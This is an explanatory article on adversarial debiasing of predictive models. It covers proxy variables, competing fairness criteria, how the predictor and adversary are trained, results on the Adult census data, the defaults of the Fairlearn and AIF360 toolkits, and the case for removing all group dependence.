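# Adversarial debiasing of predictive models, and the problem of removing all bias indiscriminately

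## Why models pick up group membership, and what it means to be unbiased

Adversarial debiasing trains a predictive model so that its predictions reveal as little as possible about a person's sex, race or other protected attribute, meaning a group characteristic on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Developers train the model, called the predictor, alongside a second model, the adversary, which learns to recover the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) described a general version of the method in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* and tried it on census data and word analogies. They conceded in a footnote that "debias" may not be quite the right word, since some bias can remain after the procedure. The method can also remove too much, because in its basic form it treats every link between prediction and group as unwanted,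 including links that make the prediction more accurate.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A predictor learns from records of past cases. Each record contains what a bank, hospital or census office knew about a person (the inputs, X) and the outcome it later recorded (Y), such as whether the person earned more than $50,000, turned out to be ill, or repaid a loan. Training adjusts the model until its prediction, Ŷ, matches Y as closely as possible. It doesn't distinguish inputs that cause the outcome from inputs that merely accompany it. If the men in the records earn more than the women, sex helps to predict income, and so does any input that reveals a person's sex.

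Deleting the column for sex, an approach computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", fails because other inputs are correlated with the protected attribute and act as proxies for it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) examines these proxies value by value in the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that researchers often use to test income predictors. One column gives each person's relationship to the household. Almost all of the 19,716 people listed there as "Husband" are men, and 99.9% of those listed as "Wife" are women. Men also make up 89% of the married people in the dataset, which is a peculiarity of the sample and not true of marriage in general. Country of birth is similarly a proxy for race. Of the 86 people born in Vietnam, 98% are in the Asian-Pacific category, which covers only 3% of the dataset.

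Proxies of this kind are easy to miss with the usual summary statistics. In the Adult data, women hold 94% of the jobs in private household service, but the correlation between having such a job and being a woman is only 0.09 because just 242 people do this work. A reviewer who screened inputs by their overall correlation with sex would keep the occupation, and a flexible model could still single those people out.

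Removing the obvious proxies isn't enough either, because many weak ones can together reveal group membership. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. A whole browsing history predicts gender much better than one such visit. Suppose a trait is normally distributed in each of two equally large groups, with means a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best guess at a person's group from that trait alone is right 54% of the time. With n independent traits of the same kind, the best guess is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is 84% for 100 traits and 98% for 400. Accuracy still rises with more traits when they overlap, as real ones do, but more slowly.

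Some inputs reveal group membership in ways that no one could remove by hand. Models can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with very high accuracy. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that predicts income from DNA. Its predictions would be better than chance in the United States, because DNA encodes ancestry and ancestry correlates with income there. Deleting a few genetic markers would not remove the effect. They argue that in datasets with many inputs, a model trained without the protected attribute reconstructs it from the other inputs and makes essentially the same predictions.

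A further difficulty is that an input can be both a proxy for group membership and good evidence about the outcome, as an artificial example from Zhang and colleagues shows. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1, and a hidden quantity, on average one unit higher in group 1, drives the outcome. The model receives the group label and a noisy measurement of the hidden quantity. Because the measurement is noisy, the label adds information, and an ordinary logistic regression gives the two inputs equal weight. Without the label, the predictions still differ by group, because the measurement averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. But the measurement is also the model's only direct evidence about the hidden quantity. Much of the dispute over adversarial debiasing concerns what to do with such inputs.

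Education is a realistic example of an input related to both race and income. In census data from California, Sharma found that at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", against 12% of the whole sample. Deleting education lowered the income predictor's AUC (the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner) from 0.896 to 0.887. The loss is small, and Sharma has a commercial interest in the finding because he works for the lender Upstart, which paid for the research and has applied for patents on an alternative to deletion. Still, removing any input that predicts the outcome within each group will make the model's predictions somewhat worse.

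Researchers define "proxy" differently. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for any input that correlates with a protected attribute, alone (a first name on a résumé) or in combination (a browsing history). Researchers at the US Federal Reserve have used a narrower definition, in which an input is a proxy only if its connection with the outcome runs entirely through group membership. Education would hardly count as a proxy for race under that definition. The wider definition is more useful for adversarial debiasing because an adversary can exploit any correlation with the group, whatever its origin.

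### What "unbiased" can mean

Group membership helps a predictor whenever the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. The share of a group for whom the outcome is positive is its base rate, which doctors call prevalence. Writing A for the protected attribute, the base rate of group a is

P(Y = 1 | A = a).

"Positive" means only that Y = 1, so a positive outcome can be a bad one, such as having an illness. Base rates often differ a great deal between groups in the datasets researchers use to test fairness methods. Ceccon and colleagues give several examples. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. In a German credit dataset, 73% of borrowers over 25 are good risks, compared with 58% of younger ones. In a collection of skin images, 28% of people with light skin and 19% of people with dark skin are recorded as having the condition in question. In chest X-ray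 data, the rates for men and women are nearly equal, at 41% and 40%. These are rates in the records and may not match the rates in the world.

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 patients in group 1 have a certain disease, as do 100 of the 1,000 in group 2, so the base rates are 30% and 10%. A perfect predictor flags exactly the patients who have the disease for treatment. Whether it is unbiased depends on how "unbiased" is defined.

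**Demographic parity** requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no prediction this means that the model flags the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

The perfect predictor violates demographic parity, since it flags 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2, so any predictor that satisfies parity here must make mistakes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, regard this as a serious flaw, because a prediction that always matches the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. Their point assumes that the recorded outcome is the actual one. The formula for demographic parity doesn't contain the outcome Y, so a hospital that drew 200 names by lot from each group would satisfy it. For the same reason, an auditor can check demographic parity even where nobody has reliable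 data on outcomes, a practical advantage that Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) stress in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*.

**Equalized odds**, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same recorded outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1.

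With y = 1, the formula means that ill patients have the same chance of being flagged in both groups (the true positive rate). With y = 0, it means that healthy patients have the same chance of a false alarm (the false positive rate). The perfect predictor meets both conditions, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in each group. The prediction may still depend on the group, but only through the outcome.

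**Equal opportunity** is a weaker version that keeps only the half about positive outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2).

Hardt and colleagues had lending in mind, with repayment as the positive outcome. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but it sets no requirement for people who would default. In medicine, a predictor that detected 80% of ill patients in both groups, but wrongly flagged 10% of healthy patients in group 1 and 20% in group 2, would meet equal opportunity but fail equalized odds.

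**Calibration by group** turns the question round and starts from the prediction. Many predictors give a risk score between 0 and 1 before anyone turns it into a yes or no. With Ŷ standing for that score, calibration by group requires that among people with the same score s the outcome is equally frequent in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = s, A = 2), for every score s.

In the strict form, both sides also equal s, so 20% of the patients with a score of 0.2 are ill. The perfect predictor gives every ill patient a 1 and every healthy patient a 0, and is calibrated in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that calibration is attractive because without it a doctor or judge has a reason to read the same score differently depending on the person's group. But calibration is a weak guarantee,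 since a hospital could give all of group 1 a score of 0.3 and all of group 2 a score of 0.1, without knowing anything else about any patient, and be perfectly calibrated.

Ordinary training tends to produce calibration by group. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on census data from California, Texas and Florida and found its income scores close to calibrated for men and women and for the three largest racial groups. But this generally works only if the model can infer group membership from its inputs. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes how calibration can fail otherwise. Suppose students from the majority hire tutors, sit an admissions test several times and report their best result, while students from a minority do not. The same test score then corresponds to different college performance in the two groups. If a model can't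 tell the groups apart and so can't fit both, it will fit the majority, because they contribute more to the average error.

Perfect predictors are rare, and the criteria differ more for imperfect ones. A predictor that correctly flags 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in each group satisfies equalized odds.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 300 | 100 |
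| Ill and flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged | 70 | 90 |
| All flagged | 310 | 170 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 77% | 47% |

About three in four flags are correct in group 1, but fewer than half are in group 2. So calibration fails, even though the predictor flags ill people at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for healthy people. The public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again, involved the reverse situation. Critics showed that black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the two sides were applying different criteria.

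Demographic parity fails in the table as well, with 31% flagged against 17%. The gap follows from a short calculation in Bargh and colleagues. If p₁ and p₂ are the base rates, and both groups share the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the difference between the shares flagged is

(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR),

here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the predictor flags the ill no more often than the healthy.

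When base rates differ between groups, no predictor can satisfy both demographic parity and calibration by group, and only a useless one can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that only a perfect predictor can then satisfy both calibration by group and equalized odds.

Anyone who trains a predictor on such groups has to decide which dependence on the group to remove, and there are three main positions. The first is to remove all of it, until nothing about the protected attribute can be recovered from the prediction or from the model's internal representation of the person. The second is to keep whatever predicts the outcome, even if it correlates with the group. The third is to accept the influence of certain legitimate factors, such as a symptom or a relevant qualification, and remove only the dependence on the group that those factors do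 not explain.

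## How the predictor and the adversary are trained

Adversarial debiasing derives directly from a method for domain adaptation, the problem of making a model work on data that differ from its training data. For example, a company may have film reviews labelled as positive or negative and want to classify unlabelled book reviews. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained networks whose first layers turn each review into a representation, meaning an internal numerical summary. One classifier uses the representation to predict whether the review is positive. A second, the adversary, uses it to predict which kind of product the review is about. Training adjusts the first layers so that the first classifier succeeds and the adversary fails. If the adversary can't distinguish the two kinds of review, the first classifier has a better chance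 of working on both.

A neural network learns by small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. After each batch of examples, backpropagation works backwards from the loss (a measure of error) to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. Each weight then moves a small step the opposite way. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which lets the same procedure train an adversary. The layer sits between the representation and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The adversary therefore gets better at its task, while the layers before the reversal change to make that task harder.

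Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the domain with a protected attribute and tested the idea with sex in the Adult census data and race in American hospital records. They train the adversary to recover the attribute from the representation, alternating its updates with those of the rest of the network, which learns to fool it. A representation that is the same for everyone would fool the adversary perfectly, so the network must also predict the outcome and, if the developer wants to reuse the representation, reconstruct the original inputs. They found the two sides hard to balance, because an adversary that is too good leaves the rest of the network with very weak gradients, and one that is too poor produces uninformative gradients.

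These early adversaries worked on representations, but Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, gave theirs only the model's output. They wanted to classify particle collisions with a score that didn't depend on uncertain features of the measurement, such as how many other collisions overlapped with the one of interest. Physicists still use the technique, although *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that covers such methods, notes that stopping short of full independence may be enough. Fairness poses the same statistical problem, with the protected attribute as the unwanted feature.

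### The training loop

Zhang and colleagues turned the output-based approach into a general method for fairness. The predictor has weights W and a loss L_P, which measures how far its scores Ŷ are from the recorded outcomes Y. The adversary has weights U and a loss L_A, which measures how badly it predicts the protected attribute A. For yes-or-no outcomes and a few groups, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Confident wrong answers add much more to this loss than confident right ones, which add almost nothing.

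Training repeats the following steps on one small batch of records after another.

1. The predictor computes a score Ŷ for each person from the inputs X.
2. The adversary receives the scores and computes, for each person, the probability of belonging to each group.
3. The adversary's weights U move a small step in the direction that lowers L_A.
4. Backpropagation computes two gradients with respect to the predictor's weights W: g, the gradient of L_P, and h, the gradient of L_A. The adversary's loss depends on W because the adversary's input comes from the predictor.
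5. The predictor's weights move a small step against the direction

g − proj_h(g) − αh.

The adversary must receive the predictor's continuous scores rather than its final yes-or-no decisions. A tiny change in the predictor's weights changes a score slightly but usually leaves the decision unchanged, so an adversary that received only decisions would supply no gradient. The developer discards the adversary when training ends. Training requires each person's group membership, but the finished predictor needs it only if it is an input, as it usually is in Zhang and colleagues' setup.

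The term proj_h(g) is the part of g that points along h, and equals (g·h / h·h) h. Subtracting it stops the predictor from gaining accuracy in a way that also helps the adversary. The last term, αh, changes the predictor in a way that makes the adversary less accurate, and the developer sets the strength of this effect with α.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. Lowering the first weight would make both the predictor and the adversary more accurate. The projection of g onto h is (3, 0). The table gives the change in the weights under the full rule and three simpler ones, and the approximate change in each loss. All entries are multiples of the step size.

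| Direction the weights move against | Step | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| g (ordinary training) | (−3, −1) | −10 | −3 |
| g − αh | (−2, −1) | −7 | −2 |
| g − proj_h(g) | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| g − proj_h(g) − αh | (1, −1) | +2 | +1 |

Without the projection, the step still lowers the adversary's loss, despite the term meant to raise it, because α would have to be above 3 to outweigh g. With the projection, the step raises the adversary's loss for any positive α. In this example it also raises the predictor's own loss, because the change in the first weight increases that loss by more than the change in the second weight reduces it.

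A gradient reversal layer applies the rule in the second row of the table, with λ in place of α. Under this rule, training can settle on a compromise where g = λh, because the pull towards accuracy and the push against the adversary cancel out. Under the rule with the projection, however, what remains of g is perpendicular to h and can't cancel αh, so the weights stop moving only if g and h are both zero. Where accuracy and independence conflict, the weights keep moving unless the developer keeps shrinking the steps.

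### How the adversary's inputs determine the fairness criterion

The same training loop can aim at different fairness criteria, depending on the adversary's inputs and training data. If the adversary receives only Ŷ, the criterion is demographic parity. If it receives both Ŷ and the recorded outcome Y, the criterion is equalized odds. If it receives only Ŷ but trains only on people with Y = 1, the criterion is equal opportunity.

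The hospital example from the previous section shows why the extra input matters. The imperfect predictor flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in each group, or 310 of the 1,000 patients in group 1 and 170 of the 1,000 in group 2. An adversary that receives only the flags can guess group 1 for every flagged patient and group 2 for everyone else. It then guesses correctly for 1,140 of the 2,000 patients (310 in group 1 and 830 in group 2), or 57%, compared with 50% by chance. The predictor can prevent this only by flagging equal shares of the two groups.

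If the adversary's input also includes whether each patient is ill, it can guess group 1 for the ill and group 2 for the healthy, and be right 60% of the time. The flags no longer improve its guesses, because three quarters of the ill patients and 44% of the healthy patients belong to group 1, flagged or not. The adversary's success comes entirely from the difference in base rates, which the predictor can't influence, so training against the adversary doesn't push the predictor to change.

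The definition of equalized odds in the paper by Zhang and colleagues (Definition 2) contains a misprint. It requires Ŷ and A to be independent given Ŷ, which is trivially true for every predictor. The independence should be conditional on Y, as it is in the formula just below the definition.

Zhang and colleagues took the idea of restricting the adversary's training records from *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017). That paper's hypothetical example is a filter for dangerous content that should not be biased by topic. An adversary trained on all content makes the filter lose everything that reveals the topic, including topic-specific signs of danger such as particular slurs. The filter can still use those signs if the adversary trains only on harmless content. In the paper's experiments on the Adult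 data, adversaries trained only on high earners or only on low earners did most to equalise the treatment of the group they were trained on.

About two thirds of the people in the Adult data are men. When Beutel and colleagues instead trained the adversary on equal numbers of men and women, it influenced the predictor much more strongly and with less variation between runs, but the predictor also lost more accuracy. Training the adversary on as few as 500 records, 1.5% of the training data, had a clear effect in most cases, which is useful to a company that knows the protected attribute of only a few customers.

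Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, found a related weakness in cross-entropy, which can train the adversary poorly when one group is much larger than the other. They replaced it with the adversary's average error within each group, so that both groups count equally.

### What follows if the adversary fails

Zhang and colleagues proved that if the best possible adversary learns nothing from the predictions, then the predictor satisfies the chosen criterion. The proof rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An adversary with no information about individuals does best by assigning everyone the same probabilities, namely the shares of the groups in the population. Its cross-entropy loss is then the entropy of A,

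H(A) = −Σ P(A = a) log P(A = a),

where the sum runs over the groups. For two equally large groups this is 0.693, using natural logarithms. An adversary that receives Ŷ can do as well as the conditional entropy H(A | Ŷ), the uncertainty about the group that remains once the prediction is known. This is never greater than H(A), and it equals H(A) exactly when Ŷ and A are independent. Any dependence at all would therefore let an optimal adversary get below H(A). If an optimal adversary can't get below it, the predictor satisfies demographic parity.

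For equalized odds, the same argument applies, except that the adversary also knows Y. Its lowest possible loss without the predictions is H(A | Y), and the predictions don't lower that loss if and only if Ŷ and A are independent among people with the same outcome.

In the hospital example, access to the flags lowers the adversary's best achievable loss from 0.693 to 0.680, so demographic parity fails. When the adversary also knows the diagnosis, its best achievable loss is 0.661 with or without the flags, so equalized odds holds.

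The proof assumes that the adversary is optimal and that the predictor fools it completely. It doesn't show that training reaches that point. Zhang and colleagues have another theorem about this, but it assumes that both models converge and that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights (a bowl with a single bottom) and concave in the predictor's weights (a dome with a single top). Neural networks generally don't have losses of this shape, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, adding that proofs in this field need some such assumption. Louppe and colleagues, who had earlier given a similar entropy argument, also left convergence unproved for the practical case in which the adversary takes only a limited number of steps between updates of the predictor.

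If the adversary can detect only linear relationships, its failure to predict A from Ŷ means that the two have no linear relationship, but Ŷ may still depend on A in other ways. For instance, the scores might have the same average in both groups but vary more in group 1. A linear adversary would not detect this difference, but a hospital that treated everyone above a high threshold would treat a larger share of group 1.

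Making the predictions fully independent of the attribute may also make them less accurate. Louppe and colleagues showed that their method finds a predictor that is both as accurate as possible and independent of the attribute, if one exists. None exists when the attribute affects where the line between positive and negative cases should run, so the developer has to choose a trade-off between accuracy and independence by setting λ.

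### An artificial example in which group membership changes sign

In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example from the previous section, the model receives a group label A and a noisy measurement u of a hidden quantity. That quantity is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The outcome is positive if the hidden quantity plus a second, independent noise term is above zero. The hidden quantity and both noise terms each have a variance of 1 within each group.

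Ordinary logistic regression produces approximately

Ŷ = σ(0.7u + 0.7A),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) converts any number into a probability. After training against an adversary for demographic parity, the predictor becomes

Ŷ = σ(0.6u − 0.6A + 0.6).

The weight on group membership has changed sign. The measurement u averages one unit higher in group 1, so subtracting A cancels the difference. The quantity u − A has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 in both groups, so the scores have the same distribution in both and contain no information about A.

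The debiased predictor in effect compares each person with the average of their own group. Suppose two people, one from each group, have the same measurement, u = 1. Since the example specifies all the distributions, we can calculate their actual chances of a positive outcome.

| | Person in group 0 | Person in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability | 66% | 79% |
| Ordinary predictor | 67% | 80% |
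| Debiased predictor | 77% | 65% |

The ordinary predictor is nearly right about both, but the debiased one ranks them in the wrong order. Across the population, the base rates are 50% in group 0 and 76% in group 1, so a predictor can give both groups the same distribution of scores only by raising group 0's scores relative to group 1's.

Without the group label, a logistic regression could satisfy demographic parity only by ignoring u, which would give everyone the same score. The predictor in the example is both informative and independent of the group because it uses the label to correct u. So a model may treat people differently because of their group even when its predictions contain no information about group membership.

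### The census experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on real data with the Adult dataset. They used logistic regression to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the aim. Debiasing lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% on a test set of 16,281 people. The following rates can be calculated from their published counts of right and wrong predictions for each sex.

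| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Share predicted to be high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Share of these who are high earners | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Both error rates were nearly equal for women and men, as intended. Zhang and colleagues report that neither remaining difference is statistically significant. But the test set contains only 590 high-earning women, so a significance test could easily miss a difference of three or four percentage points in the true positive rate.

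Debiasing barely helped high-earning women. The ordinary predictor correctly identified 325 of the 590, and the debiased one identified 327. The gap in true positive rates closed because the debiased predictor missed 222 more high-earning men. This is an example of levelling down, in which equality comes from worse results for one group rather than better results for the other. The main change for women was that the predictor wrongly classified another 193 of them as high earners. Women make up a third of the test set but account for 191 of the 249 additional errors. How much these errors matter depends on how the prediction is used. If a lender wrongly takes a woman for a high earner, she may get a loan she wants, or one she can't repay.

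The predictor still labelled men as high earners almost twice as often as women. Equalized odds permits this, because 30% of the men in the test set were high earners compared with 11% of the women. Demographic parity would have required a larger change. The fourth row of the table shows a drawback of equalized odds. Before debiasing, a prediction of high income was about equally reliable for both sexes. Afterwards it was right for 78% of the men who received it and 51% of the women. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem shows that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable for any imperfect predictor when base rates differ.

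In early runs, the algorithm got stuck in poor solutions, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, even though the adversary received the true outcomes. Zhang and colleagues solved this by increasing the adversary's influence during training. They set α = √t at step t and reduced the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t, so that the product of the two still went to zero. Early updates could then mainly improve accuracy, while later ones put more weight on satisfying the fairness criterion.

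They don't explain why the models drifted towards parity, but the formula for the adversary suggests a possible cause. The adversary first sharpens the score into a number s, which approaches 0 or 1 as the adversary learns to focus on the predictor's final decision. It then guesses a person's sex from a weighted sum of s, sY and s(1 − Y), plus a constant. There is no term for Y alone, so when s is close to 0, all three terms are too. The adversary then has to make nearly the same guess about everyone the predictor classifies as a low earner, whatever they really earn.

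With sharp scores, such an adversary can distinguish only three groups: people predicted to be low earners, high earners correctly predicted to be high earners, and low earners wrongly predicted to be high earners. To give it no information about gender, the predictor must make the proportion of women the same in all three. That implies predicting high income equally often for men and women, which is demographic parity. Adding a term for Y alone would remove the problem. But the missing term can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for why a growing α helped.

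### Predictions or representations

The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' method uses the predictor's output, while the adversaries in Edwards and Storkey's and Beutel and colleagues' methods use its internal representation. People now call both approaches "adversarial debiasing". For example, the Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry *Adversarial Debiasing* describes an adversary that uses the internal representations.

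Removing group information from the representation is a stronger requirement than removing it from the output. The predictor computes its output from the representation, so if the representation is independent of the protected attribute, the output must be too. But the output can be independent of sex even when the representation contains a great deal of information about it, because the final layer may not use that information or may cancel it out.

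Madras and colleagues argue for the stronger requirement in cases where one organisation prepares data and others build predictors from them. The first organisation can't know what the others will predict or whether they will care about fairness, but it can limit the unfairness of anything they build. Suppose someone uses the representation to build a classifier that flags 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. An adversary could copy this classifier and guess group 1 for everyone it flags and group 2 for everyone else. It would be right about 30% of group 1 and 90% of group 2. Madras and colleagues measure an adversary's success as the sum of these two shares minus one, which is 0 for guessing at random and 1 for perfect guessing. Here it is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, the same as the gap between the flagged shares. The best adversary must do at least this well, so if it scores 0.05, no classifier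 built on the representation can have a gap of more than five percentage points. Madras and colleagues proved a similar bound for equalized odds, with an adversary that also receives Y.

The bound depends on the best possible adversary, which training may not find. By the same reasoning, for yes-or-no predictions and the group-averaged measure of success, training against an optimal output-only adversary amounts to adding the gap to the predictor's loss as a penalty. Developers can add this penalty without an adversary.

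Madras and colleagues compared the two versions on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was whether a patient was over or under 70. They trained representations with each type of adversary and froze them, then used them to train new classifiers, without any fairness constraint, to predict ten kinds of insurance claim not used in the earlier training. With the representation adversary, violations of equalized odds were on average about 20% smaller than for classifiers trained directly on the data, and this version was the fairest of five on seven of the ten tasks. The output adversary did no better than a conventional penalty.

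They also trained a probe, a new classifier that tests whether the protected attribute can still be recovered from the representation. The probe identified the patient's age group 78.7% of the time when the representation had been trained with an output adversary, the same rate as with no fairness training. With the representation adversary, the rate was 76.1%. Always guessing the larger age group would be right about 74% of the time, so the representation adversary removed about half of the probe's advantage over that guess.

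Louppe and colleagues considered an adversary on the representation unnecessary, and they were right for their purpose, because physicists use only the final score. A bank that trains a model for one decision and shares nothing else doesn't need one either. Beutel and colleagues warn that enforcing the stronger requirement exactly may harm accuracy. Madras and colleagues found that an adversary tends to remove whatever the current task doesn't need, which makes the representation less useful for other tasks. To prevent this, they had to train the network to reconstruct the original inputs.

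### What two common toolkits do by default

Many developers use adversarial debiasing through ready-made software, where the choice of criterion is easy to overlook. The open-source toolkit Fairlearn defaults to demographic parity and gives the adversary only the predictor's scores. If a developer selects equalized odds instead, Fairlearn also gives the adversary the recorded outcomes.

AIF360, another open-source toolkit, has no setting for the fairness criterion. In its source code, the adversary receives the true outcomes as well as the predictions, through the same three terms that Zhang and colleagues used for equalized odds. The documentation instead suggests demographic parity, because it describes an adversary that tries to determine the protected attribute "from the predictions". The code also keeps the adversary's weight constant, at 0.1 by default, so it omits the gradual increase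 that Zhang and colleagues needed to counter the drift towards parity.

In *Orange Fairness*, Mervič (2023) ran the AIF360 version on the Adult data through Orange, a data-analysis program. Debiasing nearly closed the gap between the shares of women and men predicted to be high earners, from −17.8 percentage points to +0.8, but the gap in true positive rates went from −12.7 to +34.3 points. High-earning women had been less likely than high-earning men to receive a correct prediction, and now they were far more likely to. Mervič attributes this to an implementation that focuses on balancing outcomes between groups. That describes the result well but not the design, since the adversary receives the information it would need for equalized odds. The missing term for Y or the constant weight could account for the result, but one example isn't enough to establish the cause.

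In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five fairness toolkits and found that many important characteristics were missing or only implicit. They list the fairness definition of AIF360's adversarial method as available in its reference pages, but a developer who relied on those pages would probably expect the wrong fairness criterion.

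Choosing the right criterion doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it. Fairlearn's user guide *Adversarial Mitigation* includes two runs on the Adult data, both aimed at demographic parity. It reports the shares of people predicted to have low incomes, which are converted here to the shares predicted to have high incomes. In the first run, with little tuning, the model predicted high income for 2% of women and 52% of men, a far larger gap than the real difference in the data. The second run increased α and lowered the learning rate over time, as Zhang and colleagues had done, and the figures became 26% for women and 13% for men. The guide correctly presents this as a much smaller disparity, but the model now predicted high income twice as often for women as for men.

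## The case for removing all dependence on the group

People who favour full removal think sex or race should make no difference to a decision, either directly or through anything correlated with it. Edwards and Storkey define a decision as fair if it doesn't depend on the protected attribute, which amounts to demographic parity. Supporters accept that full removal can lower measured accuracy, but argue that the records may be unjust and that a prediction containing group information can do harm later.

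### Unjust records and equal groups

The moral argument starts from the difference between what a decision-maker wants to know and what the data contain. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) use "construct space" for the qualities that ought to determine a decision and "observed space" for the available measurements. A college may want applicants with ability and perseverance, but it has only grades, test scores and survey answers. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that the verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students. If so, a predictor trained on the scores would learn a group difference that the test created.

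Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who uses the data has to assume something about it. One possible assumption is that the measurements are roughly right, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". Full removal rests on a different one, "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have almost the same distribution of the qualities that matter for the decision:

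W(group 1, group 2) < ε.

Here ε is a small number and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to make their distribution match the other group's. Individuals within a group can still differ greatly.

Under this assumption, Friedler and colleagues proved that a rule giving both groups nearly the same distribution of decisions can't discriminate much. Their measure of discrimination is how far the whole process distorts the distances between groups, divided by how far it distorts the distances within them. If the groups' decisions are within ε′ of each other, this ratio is at most

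max(ε, ε′)/δ,

where δ is the size of a small random shift that they add to the data to avoid dividing by zero. The proof is short, since groups that start out nearly equal and receive nearly equal decisions can't have moved far apart. It concerns groups only and guarantees nothing about how individuals fare.

Friedler and colleagues also describe how the guarantee fails. Suppose one group really performs better, and biased measurement exaggerates its lead. Equal decisions then discriminate against that group, because its members receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

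On another reading of the equal-groups assumption, the groups do differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of the local school, so the college should treat them as if they were equal. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) argues that the moral questions are different, and illustrates this with an example from Reuben Binns. Suppose a lender's records show that women have repaid loans less often than men. The records may misrepresent how reliable women are because lenders gave men more leeway over late payments. Or women may find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents.

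Women aren't responsible for either cause, so anyone who thinks people shouldn't suffer for circumstances beyond their control has a reason to remove the difference. If the cause is that lenders were lenient towards men, removing the difference corrects a mistake about who will repay. But if the cause is single parenthood, the records are accurate, and the lender accepts more defaults to offset a disadvantage it didn't create.

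### Protection against later users

Full removal can also protect people from organisations that receive their data later. Richard Zemel and colleagues pioneered this approach in 2013 with a method that, as Edwards and Storkey describe it, replaces each person's record with their probabilities of belonging to various clusters. The clusters help to predict the outcome, but knowing someone's cluster reveals nothing about their group. Other people can then train any classifier on these probabilities.

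*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the situation Madras and colleagues had in mind, where one organisation prepares data for others. A trusted regulator has access to the protected attribute, cleans the data and checks how much group information remains. A company receives only the cleaned data and builds its predictor from it. The company never learns anyone's race and, if the cleaning worked, can't discriminate by race through proxies either, even if it wants to.

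A correlation with sex may be relevant to one decision and a pretext for discrimination in another. The regulator would have to know in advance which decisions the model would be used for to keep only the relevant part, but wouldn't need to know this to remove everything.

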